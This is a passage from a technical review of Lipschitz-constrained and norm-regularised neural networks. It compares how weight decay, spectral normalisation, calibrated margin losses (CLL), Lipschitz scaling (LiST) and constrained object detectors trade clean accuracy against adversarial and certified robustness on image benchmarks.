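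| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay 10⁻² | Clipping at 0.5 | ∞-norm decay 10⁻² | Best regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 20.0% | 44.1% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 34.3% |

Weight decay of 10⁻² raised the clean accuracy of all four networks by 1.1 to 1.8 points, but lowered their accuracy under attack by 4 to 12 points. Liang and Huang conclude that regularising the norms improves generalisation and can slightly hurt robustness.

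Their full results are more mixed. Of the 80 regularised networks, 25 did better under attack than the same network without regularisation. ResNet-18 reached its best result, 44.1%, with singular values clipped at 0.1, the tightest limit they tried. They give only one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results are better evidence that these methods are unreliable than that they harm robustness.

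The strongest weight decay, 0.1, harmed every network. Clean accuracy fell to about 53% for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, 19% for RegNetX, and 10% for SENet-18, which is no better than guessing.

### Where the regularised networks regained their gain

Liang and Huang noticed that while the norms of the regularised layers shrank, the scaling factors in the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew very large. Tsuzuku and colleagues had suspected the same kind of compensation in Parseval networks. Liang and Huang therefore repeated the norm decay experiments with a cap of 5 on the norm of each batch normalisation layer.

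The cap reduced the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 with 1-norm decay of 10⁻² from 92.5% to 10.4%. The penalty was strong enough to stop the network from learning, and only the growing scaling factors had allowed it to train before the cap. With a weaker decay of 10⁻⁴, the networks trained normally, but their accuracy under attack stayed close to that of the unregularised networks, except for VGG-11, which rose from 60.2% to 64.9%.

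Liang and Huang take this as further evidence that regularising norms is ineffective. But eight layers, each capped at 5, can together multiply a change in their input by up to 390,625, so the experiment didn't impose a small bound on the whole network. Chiron and colleagues did impose one, and their networks were far more robust than ordinarily trained ones. The results are compatible if limiting the gain of the whole network improves robustness much more than shrinking only some of the layers, which has little effect.

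Liang and Huang also attacked one network with a real bound, an earlier design with orthogonal convolutions. Its accuracy was 72.2% on clean images and 8.4% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, where the best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5%. However, the design limits sensitivity to ℓ2 changes, and a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the largest change allowed in Chiron and colleagues' tests.

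Liang and Huang suggest why regularisation might hurt: an unconstrained network can find a solution that is smooth near the data, but a constrained one may have to give up some of this smoothness to keep its accuracy, which is what training rewards. The two-point example shows how this could happen. With L = 1, the function can no longer rise only in the gap, so to keep a margin of 1 it has to rise all the way from one point to the other, which increases its slope at the data from 0 to 1.

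In that example, the extra slope does not reduce robustness because the boundary does not move. Robustness drops only if the boundary moves closer to the data, which can happen when the limit changes which function has the lowest loss. Liang and Huang did not measure the local slope of their networks, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Adversarial training and larger weights

Robustness does not seem to require small norms. Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three versions of adversarial training, which is meant to make networks robust, and found that the layers' ∞-norms were about as large as after ordinary training, or larger. In SENet-18 they were much larger.

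Comparing the weight norms of single layers can mislead in networks with batch normalisation, because a large norm in a layer followed by batch normalisation need not mean that the network's output changes sharply with its input. If all the weights of a convolution become ten times larger, so does the standard deviation of its output. Batch normalisation then divides by that standard deviation, which leaves the result unchanged.

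In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, they multiplied together the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). The product was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. It was still larger after they divided it by the margin on the training images, so larger logits alone don't explain the difference.

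Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small norms can't fit the perturbed training images, which would force training towards larger weights. They caution that testing this properly would require much larger experiments.

The two-point argument gives some support to the idea. Let the two examples be a distance d apart, and let an attacker move each by up to ε, where 2ε is less than d. The attacker can move them towards each other until only d − 2ε separates them, so their worst margins add up to at most L·(d − 2ε), and

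average adversarial loss ≥ log(1 + exp(−L·(d − 2ε)/2)).

With d = 2 and ε = 0.5, adversarial training needs L = 2 to reach the floor of 0.313 that ordinary training reaches with L = 1. Fitting perturbed examples as well as clean ones therefore takes a larger L, and the product of the spectral norms must be at least L. This sets only a minimum for the product, and the argument doesn't require norms as large as those in trained networks.

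### Weight decay during adversarial training

Large weights may still be a problem for adversarially trained networks, because these networks generalise badly. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-19 misclassified 0.02% of the perturbed training images in CIFAR-10, but 58.92% of the perturbed test images. After ordinary training, the same architecture misclassified none of the unperturbed training images and 10.45% of the unperturbed test images.

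Their theory connects this gap to the weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well some function in a class can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs, and a class that can match any pattern is prone to overfitting. The adversarial version applies this measure to the loss on perturbed inputs. Xiao and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times

(B + ε) · h · √(l·log l) · M₁ · M₂ · … · M_l / √n,

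where B is the maximum length of an input, h the width of the network, l the number of layers, n the number of training examples and M_j the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j. They also prove a lower bound that contains the same product of norms. For real networks, though, the upper bound exceeds 10⁹, while an error rate can't exceed 1. It suggests that smaller norms should help generalisation but can't predict by how much.

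Xiao and colleagues tested this by raising the weight decay from 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³ during adversarial training. The gap between training and test error narrowed and was smallest somewhere between 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³. Meanwhile, the training error kept rising. From 6 × 10⁻³ onwards, more than 5% of the perturbed training images had negative margins. At 9 × 10⁻³ the network had learned nothing, and both errors were 90%. (Their main text puts the failure at 10⁻².)

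A narrow gap thus does not show that a network is robust, since a network that guesses has no gap. For their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which they had found best for robust accuracy. This is lower than any value in the sweep. Even with the decay that gave the smallest norm measure, the adversarially trained network had a measure of 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the value for ordinary training.

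An earlier paper, *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022), found a way to get smaller weights and more robustness at once. It first compared different fixed levels of weight decay during adversarial training. With too little decay, accuracy on perturbed validation images peaked and then fell as training went on, which researchers call robust overfitting. With too much, the network couldn't fit the training data and was less robust overall.

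They then let the strength of the decay change at every step, according to

λ_t = c · ‖gradient of the loss‖ / ‖weights‖,

where c is a constant. The pull of the decay on the weights therefore stays in a fixed proportion to the pull of the classification loss. When the loss gradient fades, the decay fades with it. The table compares the best fixed decay with the best adaptive one, using AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The weight norm is the length of all the weights taken as one vector.

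| Images | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive | Accuracy under attack, fixed | Accuracy under attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 | 13.4 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 | 15.0 | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 102.1 | 5.4 | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.4 | 9.1 | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 19.9 | 13.9 | 32.4% | 39.2% |

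Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points. Ghiasi and colleagues report the training loss together with the weight penalty. For CIFAR-10, subtracting the penalty leaves an adversarial loss of about 0.02 with fixed decay and 0.06 with adaptive decay. The network trained with adaptive decay had a fifth of the weight norm but fitted the perturbed images almost as well, which counts against the idea that fitting them requires large weights. For CIFAR-100, the same subtraction gives 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.47 with adaptive decay. The network with smaller weights fitted that training data much less closely but still did better on test images.

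Ghiasi and colleagues say only that the smaller norms might contribute to the improvement. Their caution is sensible, because their network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contains batch normalisation, which makes its total weight norm a poor guide to its slope. The adaptive method also changes the course of training in ways unrelated to the final size of the weights.

### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

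In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) scaled down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeded a set limit. Their main experiments used no weight decay and no batch normalisation, which could have undone the limit. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the limit raised accuracy under attack by 9 points after adversarial training with a single-step attack and by 11 points with a 15-step attack. Both attacks used perturbations about 5% of the average length of an image vector. The gain was 4 points with a third training method, which penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them. Almost all of the 42 combinations of data, architecture and training method improved.

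Most of the benefit seems to come from better generalisation. Without the limit, adversarially trained networks could memorise random labels only slightly more slowly than ordinary ones. With a suitable limit, they struggled to memorise random labels but did as well or better on test images with the true labels. Farnia and colleagues chose the limit, β, from four to six values by testing each on 500 validation images, so their results support a well-chosen limit rather than the smallest possible one.

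They also found that the limit made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, which Liang and Huang did not see with most of their regularised networks. The absence of batch normalisation may explain the difference, although the attacks in the 2018 study were weaker than AutoAttack. Adversarial training alone helped more than the limit alone, and the two together worked best.

### Surviving an attack and proving robustness

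All four studies measured robust accuracy by attacking the networks, so their figures are upper estimates. The weight norms of an adversarially trained network can't be used to guarantee these accuracies. If the product of its layers' norms is around 10¹², even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of less than 10⁻¹¹.

Chiron and colleagues' constrained networks do worse against known attacks, but part of their robustness is proven. This kind of proof relies on a bound on L that is small relative to the margins, and limiting the layers' norms is the simplest way to get one. A proven bound on the local slope would also be enough, and some training methods are designed to give one instead.

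## What happens when the bound is raised or the outputs are rescaled?

A certificate needs a known bound on L, but that bound can be higher than 1. A higher bound lets the training loss fall further and still gives a guarantee, although every image needs a larger margin for the same certified radius. One can raise the bound directly, by allowing each layer a larger norm, or indirectly, by multiplying the logits inside the loss. In a plain stack of layers, both methods lead to the same best classifier.

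### Raising the limit on each layer

Béthune and colleagues cite *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Henry Gouk and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that adjusting a network's Lipschitz constant controls how well the network generalises. The obvious way to adjust the constant is to give every layer a limit other than 1.

Because the limits multiply, a small increase in each one greatly raises the maximum L. Ten layers with a limit of 1.5 each allow an L of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and twenty such layers allow about 3,325. To keep the maximum L at 58 with twenty layers, each limit would have to be about 1.22.

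For two points of opposite class at distance 0.5, raising L from 1 to 58 reduces the lowest possible loss from 0.576 to less than a millionth, so the constraint hardly affects the loss. But a certified radius of 0.14 now requires a margin of 11.5 instead of 0.2. Cross-entropy gives an example with a margin of 11.5 a gradient weight of only about 0.00001, so training does almost nothing to push margins that far.

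In a plain stack, the choice of which layers get the higher limits doesn't affect which functions the network can represent, because a positive factor in any layer can be moved through ReLU or sorting to the output. Ten limits of 1.5 therefore allow the same functions as nine limits of 1 and a limit of about 58 on the last layer. Training may still differ, because the factors change the size of the gradients in each layer.

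### Why a temperature acts as a limit on L

The combined factor at the output could just as well be part of the loss. With two classes and a temperature τ, the loss on an example with label y is

log(1 + exp(−y·τ·f(x))).

If a function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then g = τ·f has a constant of at most τ, and the loss of g at temperature 1 equals the loss of f at temperature τ. Conversely, dividing any τ-Lipschitz function by τ gives a 1-Lipschitz one. Searching all 1-Lipschitz functions at temperature τ is therefore the same as searching all τ-Lipschitz functions at temperature 1. The lowest loss and the decisions are the same in both cases, and so are the certificates, because |g(x)|/τ = |f(x)|.

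The same substitution works with more than two classes, since multiplying all the logits by τ leaves their order unchanged. The equivalence applies to the best function but not to every training step. At the same weights, the gradient is τ times larger, so plain gradient descent needs a smaller learning rate. Adam largely compensates by rescaling its steps.

### Rescaling a finished network

Rescaling the logits of a trained network changes the margin and L by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. A factor inside the loss, however, changes which function minimizes the loss. In the three-point example, the best function at L = 1 outputs 2.34 at the two positive points and 1.34 at the negative one. Multiplying these outputs by 5 gives 11.7 and 6.7, so the negative point is still misclassified. Training with L = 5 gives 3.71 and −1.29, which classifies all three points correctly.

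The contrast is just as clear in real networks. Chiron and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1 and had to multiply its logits by only about 1.85 to calibrate it well. But when they trained networks with different limits, confidence matched accuracy best at L ≈ 32. The best factor measured at L = 1 therefore can't be used as the limit for a second run. Chiron and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to accuracy, because the network with L = 1 makes many more errors, so it should be less confident and its logits need less enlargement.

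### From robust to accurate

Béthune and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, using small convolutional networks with about 400,000 parameters and L = 1. They varied the temperature of the cross-entropy loss, the required margin of the hinge loss, and the settings of a loss that combines the hinge with the average margin. For each loss, the results lay along a curve from high clean accuracy to high robustness.

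With well-chosen settings, a small network of this kind reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. This shows that a network with L = 1 can be accurate, but not that accurate networks have useful certificates. Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 128 had almost the same clean accuracy, 88.6%, but could certify less than 1% of the images at a radius of 0.14.

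A separate experiment with another small network gives figures for individual temperatures. The attack is PGD with an ℓ2 budget.

| τ | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 43.4% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 48.2% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
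| 4 | 62.1% | 56.8% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The best temperature for certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, from 2 at a radius of 0.14 to 1 at 0.28 and 0.5 at 0.42. No single degree of tightness is therefore best at every radius, even for one network and one set of images. Raising the temperature τ from 4 to 8 is not worthwhile at any radius, since it adds 0.7 points of clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy by at least 11 points.

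A higher temperature also makes the certificates less informative. At τ = 0.5, certified accuracy is less than 4 points below accuracy under attack, but at τ = 8 the gap is almost 22 points.

The same experiment bears on Gouk and colleagues' claim about generalisation. Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At higher temperatures, the network needed more images before its training and validation accuracies came close. At a low temperature the two were close, but both levelled off at a low value. An unconstrained network had a large gap between them. Béthune and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed L, the lowest possible training loss approaches the lowest possible test loss as the training set grows. The proof gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict how much data a given L requires.

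### Requiring a minimum margin

Temperature alone has a weakness. Once an example is on the right side of the boundary, a high τ makes its gradient fade quickly, whether or not the example is far enough away to get a certificate. An offset ξ (the Greek letter xi) corrects this. The loss subtracts ξ from the logit of the correct class during training, which in the two-class case gives

log(1 + exp(−τ·(m − ξ))),

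where m is the margin. An example with a margin of exactly ξ now has a loss of 0.69, as if it lay on the decision boundary, and half of the maximum gradient weight. After training, the offset is dropped and the network classifies with its ordinary logits.

In a network with L = 16 built into its layers and τ = 1, a certified radius of 0.14 requires a margin of 3.2. At that margin, ordinary cross-entropy gives an example a weight of only 0.04, while setting ξ = 3 raises the weight to 0.45. Training therefore keeps moving the example away from the decision boundary until it is safely beyond the required distance.

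As τ grows, this loss divided by τ approaches max(0, ξ − m), the hinge loss with a required margin of ξ. Adjusting the temperature and offset can therefore produce any loss in the range from ordinary cross-entropy to the hinge loss. The offset, like the hinge loss, helps only if L is bounded.

### Calibrating the loss to the margin

Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, found a fault in earlier losses that were meant to produce such margins. One of these is GloRo, short for "globally robust". GloRo places no fixed limit on L. Instead, it computes the product bound at each step and subtracts from the margin the most that an attacker with budget ε could remove. In the two-class case, the loss is

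log(1 + exp(−(m − ε·L))).

Training can lower this loss by rescaling the network's weights, which changes m and L together. Larger weights lower the loss if most examples have margins above ε·L, and smaller weights lower it if many fall short. With a large ε, training can therefore shrink L until all the outputs are small, while the logistic curve in the loss stays the same width.

The loss then hardly distinguishes safe examples from unsafe ones, so moving an example out of the unsafe zone barely lowers it. Suppose L has shrunk to 1 and ε is 0.15. An example on the decision boundary has a loss of 0.77, one at exactly the required distance has 0.69, and one at twice that distance has 0.62. Losch and colleagues add that the small L itself makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit the data.

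Their Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL) divides the margin by L, so that it becomes a distance in the input space, and then stretches the logistic curve to suit the required distance:

log(1 + exp(−(m/L − ε)/σ)), with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

A small penalty λ·L² keeps the network's own constant from growing without end. The user chooses p, which Losch and colleagues call the slack. It is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct class of an example exactly on the decision boundary. The smaller p is, the more heavily the loss penalizes examples inside the margin. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.15, the three losses of 0.77, 0.69 and 0.62 become 1.90, 0.69 and 0.16.

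Since f/L always has a constant of at most 1, CLL amounts to training a 1-Lipschitz function with an offset of ε and a temperature of

1/σ = log((1 − p)/p) / ε.

This constant determines how closely the network can fit its data, and it no longer depends on the size of the weights. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.15, it is 11.6. A smaller p gives a larger constant, so a network that can separate the classes well can have little slack and a steep function.

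In GloRo, by contrast, a temperature has no such effect. Losch and colleagues multiplied the logits in its loss by various factors and found no change in the effective constant and little or no change in accuracy. Training can cancel any factor by rescaling the weights. The equivalence between τ and L holds only if a hard limit or the division by L fixes the scale of the network.

The benefit is clearest on a toy problem. Losch and colleagues drew points from two interleaved crescents that are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier can certify every point at a radius of 0.15. CLL did so with p = 10⁻¹², which gives an effective constant of about 184. GloRo did not, and when the researchers set a margin wider than the data allow, its boundary came out nearly straight. Networks with L = 1 in every layer certified at most 90% of the points, whether they had 3, 7 or 25 layers. CLL with a large p also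 produced an almost straight boundary, so the cause is the low effective constant rather than something peculiar to GloRo.

### What the calibrated loss gains on images

For the image experiments, Losch and colleagues chose ε and p so that CLL would at least match the clean accuracy of the method it replaced. Each cell in the table lists the earlier method's figure, then CLL's on the same architecture. In SOC, CPL and SLL, every layer has a constant of 1. The effective constant applies to the difference between two logits, so it equals √2 for a network with L = 1 and no temperature.

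| Images | Earlier method | Effective constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 7.4 → 11.6 | 77.4% → 77.3% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 5.6 → 14.7 | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 1.4 → 11.8 | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 6.7 → 10.6 | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |
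| CIFAR-100 | CPL | 1.6 → 7.6 | 47.8% → 47.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | 12.6% → 21.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo | 3.9 → 10.6 | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 9.0% → 10.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SOC | 6.4 → 11.6 | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 7.5% → 15.5% |

In six of the seven comparisons, CLL raised certified accuracy at the small radius by 1.5 to 5 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The CLL figures are averages over nine runs, which differed little. On Tiny ImageNet, a network with 4.3 million parameters trained with CLL also slightly outperformed a published design with 39 million, scoring 25.3% against 24.7% at a radius of 0.14.

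SLL, the exception, already had a temperature and an offset in its original loss. Under CLL, the network's own constant grew from 1.4 to about 59, yet the results stayed the same. The gains elsewhere therefore seem to come from the temperature and offset rather than from allowing large weights. A higher effective constant doesn't always explain an improvement either. In another network trained on CIFAR-10, this constant was lower with CLL than with GloRo (11.6 versus 15.8), while certified accuracy was higher (61.3% versus 58.4%).

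Losch and colleagues also varied p on CIFAR-10. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 peaked at 61.9% with p = 0.4. Most of the constants they report match their formula only if p is replaced by p/2. With that change, the effective constant falls from 35 to 2.7 over the sweep and is about 9 at the peak. Dividing the constant at the peak by √2 gives L ≈ 6.5, within the range where Chiron and colleagues' sweep of fixed limits also peaked.

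### Letting the network's confidence set the limit

With CLL, the user still has to choose two settings. Chiron and colleagues' method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), finds L during training by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy. It sets aside a tenth of the training images, then proceeds as follows.

1. Train for one pass through the remaining images under the current limit L.
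2. Compute the logits for the images set aside, and find the number T for which dividing these logits by T gives the lowest cross-entropy.
3. Replace L with L/T, and rescale all the layers to match the new limit.
4. Repeat until L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes.
5. Fix L, return the images set aside to the training set, and train for another 100 passes.

If the network is under-confident, T is below 1 and the limit loosens. For example, if L = 10 and T = 0.8, the next limit is 12.5. The limit tightens if the network is over-confident, because T is then above 1.

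In every run, L rose quickly at first, because the network had learned little and its outputs had low confidence. As the network learned to tell the classes apart, it became over-confident, and L fell slowly until T was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues started from L = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the final values differed by less than 3%. Their main run ended at L = 34.66, which corresponds to a factor of 1.22 for each of the 18 layers on the longest path.

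This agreement is not very surprising, because the rule corrects the scale of the logits after every pass, which soon removes most of the effect of the starting value. It is still useful, because nobody has to guess a good value in advance. A full run took about 15 hours on one graphics card.

Chiron and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a limit L at which T = 1. T is below 1 when L is very small and above 1 when L is very large, so if it changes continuously, it must equal 1 somewhere in between. They acknowledge that continuity is an assumption about training, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

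### What LiST achieves

The table compares LiST on CIFAR-10 with the fixed limits closest to it in clean accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 0.5 | Certified at 0.14 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
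| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% | 1.2% |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 13.5% |

Raising the offset from 0 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points and nearly doubles certified accuracy. The offset makes the network produce larger margins, which look over-confident once the offset is removed. LiST should then tighten L, so the final network probably has a lower constant and larger margins relative to it.

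LiST barely improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness over the fixed limits. Compared with L = 4, LiST with an offset of 3 gains about a point on each measure of robustness and loses about a point of clean accuracy. It clearly improves calibration, since it avoids the severe under-confidence of the network with L = 4.

The certified figure for offset 0 is also somewhat uncertain. It is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. In another experiment, Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of only 25.8% for the same offset and L = 34.66, and they don't explain the difference.

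Chiron and colleagues' tests with less data show that a well-calibrated network is not necessarily robust. LiST settled at L = 34.66 with 50,000 training images, 15.71 with 10,000, and 5.20 with 1,000. They attribute the decrease to an easier task, but overfitting seems a likelier cause, since a network trained on few images becomes over-confident on new images at a lower L. Cutting the data from 50,000 to 10,000 images raised certified accuracy from 25.8% to 37.6%, although clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%. The limit LiST reached with the full data was therefore far too loose for the best certified accuracy.

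The last step, returning the set-aside images to the training set, raised clean accuracy by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and, in single runs, by 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Chiron and colleagues argue that this step cannot harm generalisation because a larger training set lowers the upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because the gap can grow even when its upper bound falls.

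The LiST paper states several limits of its method. More than one value of L may give T = 1. The value also depends on the architecture, the data augmentation and the optimiser, so it can't carry over to a different setup. Calibration doesn't maximise certified robustness, so the user still has to choose the offset, but LiST reduces the number of settings from two to one.

### Raising the bound in an object detector

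Object detection is harder than classification because the network has to find every object in an image, name it and draw a box around it. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a constrained version of SSD, a well-known detector, with nearly orthogonal convolutions and sorting in place of ReLU. They left the part that predicts the boxes unconstrained because it performs regression, where the size of the output matters.

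This detector lost a lot of accuracy on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Lébé and colleagues therefore made a scaled variant, SLipSSD, which multiplies the output of each convolution by

√(fan-out / fan-in),

where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of connections into and out of a unit. For convolutions with the same kernel size, the ratio is the number of output channels divided by the number of input channels. In a stack of such layers, the intermediate widths cancel. If the stack widens from 3 colour channels to 512, the factors multiply to √(512/3), or about 13, however many layers there are. The bound therefore rises with the width of the network and doesn't compound with depth, as a limit of 1.5 per layer would.

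The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The three attacks target the class scores, the box positions and the detector's ability to detect objects at all. Their ℓ2 budget was 3 on Pascal VOC and 1 on KITTI (street scenes) and LARD (runways seen from approaching aircraft).

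| Images | Detector | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
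| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

On Pascal VOC, the higher bound recovered 8.5 of the 22.1 points lost to the constraint, but about halved the scores under attack. On KITTI, it recovered all the lost points, and the scaled detector kept most of the robustness. The constraint had barely reduced accuracy on LARD, so there was little reason to raise the bound. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on a varied set like Pascal VOC. They also note that orthogonal layers can't start from pretrained weights, which may itself reduce accuracy.

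Lowering the temperature τ in the classification loss also made the detector, SLipSSD, less accurate and more robust, even though the part that predicts the boxes was unconstrained. Lébé and colleagues multiply the logits by τ and then divide the classification loss by τ, so that a large τ doesn't make this loss dominate the loss for the boxes.

All these robustness figures come from attacks, since nobody has yet derived a robustness certificate for object detection from a Lipschitz bound. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the trained detector runs at the same speed.

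Lébé and colleagues also trained the scaled variant adversarially on Pascal VOC and tested it with a budget of 5. It scored 2.9 points lower than an adversarially trained SSD on clean images and 1.4 to 3.6 points lower on the two attacks used in training. It scored 1.6 to 15.3 points higher on the four attacks left out of both detectors' training.

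## Can a penalty or a local constraint replace a hard limit on every layer?

A certificate needs a valid upper bound on how fast the output can change near an image, but it doesn't require each layer to obey a limit chosen in advance. One can train without fixed limits and measure the norms afterwards, limit the product of the norms instead of each one, or calculate a separate bound around every image. These methods give training more freedom than a fixed limit on every layer, but some weaken the guarantee and others take much more computation.

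### Penalties that pull singular values towards 1

Parseval networks get their small norms from a penalty. For each hidden weight matrix W, Cisse and colleagues start from

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. A singular value s adds (β/2)·(s² − 1)² to the penalty, which is zero only at s = 1. The penalty therefore pushes larger singular values down and smaller ones up.

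The classification loss usually pulls upwards. If g is the rate at which this loss falls as s grows, training settles where the two slopes cancel:

g = 2β · s · (s² − 1).

If g is positive, s ends up above 1. The two-point example, where the singular value is W itself and g is 1/(1 + exp(W)), shows by how much.

| β | W at the compromise | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.234 |
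| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.127 |
| 0.001 | 2.99 | 0.049 |

A hard limit of 1 would hold the loss at 0.313. In a real network, g depends on the data, the other layers and the stage of training, so β alone doesn't determine the final norms. Small excesses over 1 also multiply across layers. With twenty layers, the product bound is about 3 if every norm settles at 1.06 and about 300 if every norm settles at 1.33.

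Anyone who wants a certificate therefore has to measure the norms after training and multiply them. The resulting guarantee is as valid as one from a hard limit, but nobody knows until training ends whether the bound will be small enough to be useful.

In practice, Cisse and colleagues don't add the penalty to the loss. After each gradient update, they apply a separate step,

new W = (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W,

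which moves each singular value from s to s + β·s·(1 − s²). As Brau and colleagues point out, with β = ½ this is a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix. Three repetitions take a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944, 0.995 and 0.99997. The Parseval networks for CIFAR-10 used β = 0.0003, which moves 0.8 only to 0.80009 in one step. Many small steps can add up, though. In a fully connected network that Cisse and colleagues examined, the singular values ended up tightly clustered around 1.

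The same penalty setting can also be loose at the start of training and much tighter at the end. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 while β stayed the same, so the pull towards 1 became 125 times stronger relative to the classification gradient.

The step applies only to hidden layers. The output layer has ordinary weight decay, so it can still enlarge the logits, and nothing fixes the whole network's L in advance. The penalty also helped much less than adversarial training. At the largest perturbation in the CIFAR-10 tests, again under a single-step attack, the Parseval network scored 69.1% and the ordinary network 67.2%. An adversarially trained network without the penalty scored 84.9%.

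### Penalising only the largest singular value

A penalty can also leave most of the matrix alone. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add

(λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²)

to the loss, where the norms are spectral norms. The gradient of this term acts only on the direction that each matrix stretches most. If a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, weight decay shrinks all three by the same proportion, while the spectral penalty shrinks only the 3. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay can destroy useful information about the input because it shrinks every direction.

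This penalty pulls the largest singular value towards 0 instead of 1, so only the classification loss keeps it from reaching 0. In the two-point example, training settles where 1/(1 + exp(W)) = λ·W, which gives W ≈ 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and W ≈ 1.63 for λ = 0.1.

The extra computation is small because Yoshida and Miyato run only one step of power iteration per update. They start it from the previous update's vector, which is a good guess since the weights change little between updates.

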